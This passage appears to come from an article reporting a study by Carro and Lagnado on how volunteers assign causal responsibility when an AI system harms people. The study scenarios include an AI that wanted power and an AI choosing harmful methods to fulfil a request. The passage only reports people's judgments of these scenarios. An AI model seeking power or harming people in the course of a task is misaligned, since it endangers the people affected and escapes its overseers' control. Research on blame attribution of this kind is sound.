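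Unexpectedly, the volunteers also gave about the same rating to the AI that wanted power and the AI that only chose how to fulfil the user's request, so the choice of method mattered much more to them than the origin of the goal. When the AI chose the method, they rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model that directed it, even though the language model held the system's goal. Carro and Lagnado think they did so because the tool was closer to the harm.
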